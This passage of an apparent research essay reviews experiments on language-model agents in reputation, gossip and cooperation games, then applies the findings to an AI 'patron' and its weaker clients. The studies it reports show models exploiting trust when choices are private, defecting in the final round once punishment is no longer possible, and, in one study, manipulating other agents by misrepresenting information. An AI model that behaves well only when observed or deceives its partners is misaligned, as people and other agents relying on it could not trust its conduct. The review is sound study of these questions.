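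The same models responded far more to the other player's reputation than to their own. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Press found nearly the reverse in the Berlin crises, where Western officials worried about their own record while ignoring Khrushchev's. A population of such models might punish a patron's betrayal severely, even though each model would do little to avoid that punishment if it were the patron.

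When the choice was private, the reasoning models also sometimes took advantage of trust, cheating strangers with the best possible score more often than those with a slightly worse one. Jung and colleagues describe this as a small deviation, so it may not mean much. If the effect is real, a loyal client whose complaints reach no one would have particular reason to worry.

These were all small models with openly available weights and roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1). The leading commercial models are much more capable. The audience was also imaginary, since each game lasted one round and no future opponent saw the score. The result therefore shows only how the models reacted to a sentence about being watched.

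Jung and colleagues also reminded models that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total score. In repeated play with the same partner, the reminder made a Qwen model much better at telling generous partners from exploitative ones, and the gap between its cooperation rates with the two rose from 53 points to 80. The reminder also made its cooperation last longer in groups, but it did not improve how an instruction-tuned model responded to different partners.

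They conclude that a reminder about future reputations can restore cooperation. But the reminder did not mention reputation, and its main results come from tests of repeated play and groups, not from the comparison of public and private choices. These results are good evidence that some models neglect the future unless prompted to consider it, but they don't show whether the reminder would make models protect their own reputations in front of strangers.

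### Complaints that others can hear

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies gossip using a game in which one player decides whether to give something to another at a loss to itself. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot repay a gift or punish a refusal. But in some versions, the recipient can send a message about the first player to everyone else.

Players alternate between giving and receiving. A giver loses c now, but a player with a good reputation can expect a gift worth b in the next round, which is worth δb today. A selfish player should therefore give if δb is at least c. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, δ must be at least one third. Without messages, nobody else learns what the giver did, so a selfish player has no reason to give.

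Four reasoning models behaved much as this theory predicts. When the game had no fixed end, they never gave without gossip and gave 69 to 100 percent of the time with it. When they knew which round would be the last, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, as backward induction implies. They also gave more often when future payoffs counted for more. Some models without extended reasoning gave even when it was not in their interest.

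Gossip worked far better in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues than records did in the one by Tewolde and colleagues, although the models, games and discount factors were all different. Part of the reason may be that recipients could criticise or praise the giver in their messages, whereas a record only shows a move. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a simple 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the players had been given a shared meaning for the two signals, and even then some models cooperated less. A client's complaint may likewise matter because it gives other allies an interpretation of what the patron did.

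The players could also resist some false complaints. Zhu and colleagues added two players who gave nothing, praised each other and slandered everyone else. Most models compared the gossip with their own experience, and so still earned more than these two. A client that exaggerates its mistreatment may also struggle to convince allies who deal with the patron themselves.

The recipient is like a client for one round, since it needs help and can only talk. But in the next round it becomes a giver and has something others want. A permanent client might never have that, and other players would then lose nothing by ignoring what it says.

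### How much depends on the model

The largest comparison of models shows that generalising from any one of them is risky. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similar to one another in coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did.

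Cooperation rates also changed greatly between model generations from the same developer. Google's rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but those are both small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. It is therefore realistic to worry that a retrained patron might behave differently under the same name.

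The last round of a ten-round game shows whether a model cooperates when it can no longer suffer for cheating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like the weak store in Kreps and Wilson's model, so a client could have leverage over such a patron until near the end. Claude's behaviour looks more like a preference for cooperating, which might protect a client without giving it leverage. Affonso points out that Claude may also simply not have applied backward induction.

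Differences in instructions may also explain part of this variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always cheated in the single games run by Tewolde and colleagues, where the prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points. The sample prompt in Affonso's paper gives the rules and the points but no such instruction. A company or government that deployed an AI patron would also give it instructions, and those might affect how it treats clients as much as any disposition it acquired in training.

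### From players to patrons

In the numerical example of an AI patron with human and AI partners, the patron's choice depended on whether its AI partners would cooperate less after it betrayed humans. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers some evidence about how models generalise from one player to another. In its experiment, eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, shared out points over ten rounds. The agents mostly copied the behaviour they saw around them and used the group names to decide how to treat strangers. But where a model could track an individual's reputation, that reputation overrode the group name.

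This gives some support to the hope that AIs would judge a patron by what it had done and not just by whether it belonged to their side. But both groups in the experiment consisted of AI agents, and the difference between humans and AIs is far less arbitrary than a difference in made-up group names. The same paper cites an audit which found that most reported group effects among language models disappear or reverse under proper controls.

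Experiments that give models unequal power more closely resemble the relationship between patron and client. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies cooperation among such agents, and some agents in its case studies manipulate others by misrepresenting information. An AI patron that did this could keep its partners from learning how it treated a client, which would lower q. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models each play all six roles in a dispute over Greenland and uses their choices to estimate what each model values in each role. It is probably the existing experiment closest to one about a weaker ally.

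No published experiment seems to have paired a model with a weaker partner that depends on it and then tested whether the model is more generous when its reputation is at stake. The studies that test reputation mostly use players of equal strength, and the one that mentions allies does not include them as players.

The games also differ greatly from protecting a community for decades, since they last only a few rounds or turns and the players lose only points. According to earlier work cited in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, models can be far more generous than people in hypothetical games where they lose nothing by giving, and their generosity depends on the prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests how models respond to the number of powers, the length of the game and the chance to communicate, but explicitly does not claim that models behave like states or human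 leaders. A future patron may also behave differently from today's models, because it will have different training, a longer memory and real resources to lose.

A more useful experiment would make one model the patron of a client that takes more resources to support than it returns, and let other models choose whether to keep trading with the patron after it supports or abandons the client. Researchers could vary whether the other models are told about an abandonment, whether the client can complain, and whether the other models are in a similar position to the client. They should also run the experiment without telling the patron that its allies will defect. The extra support the patron gives when the other models would be told about an abandonment would directly measure how much leverage the client gets from the patron's reputation.
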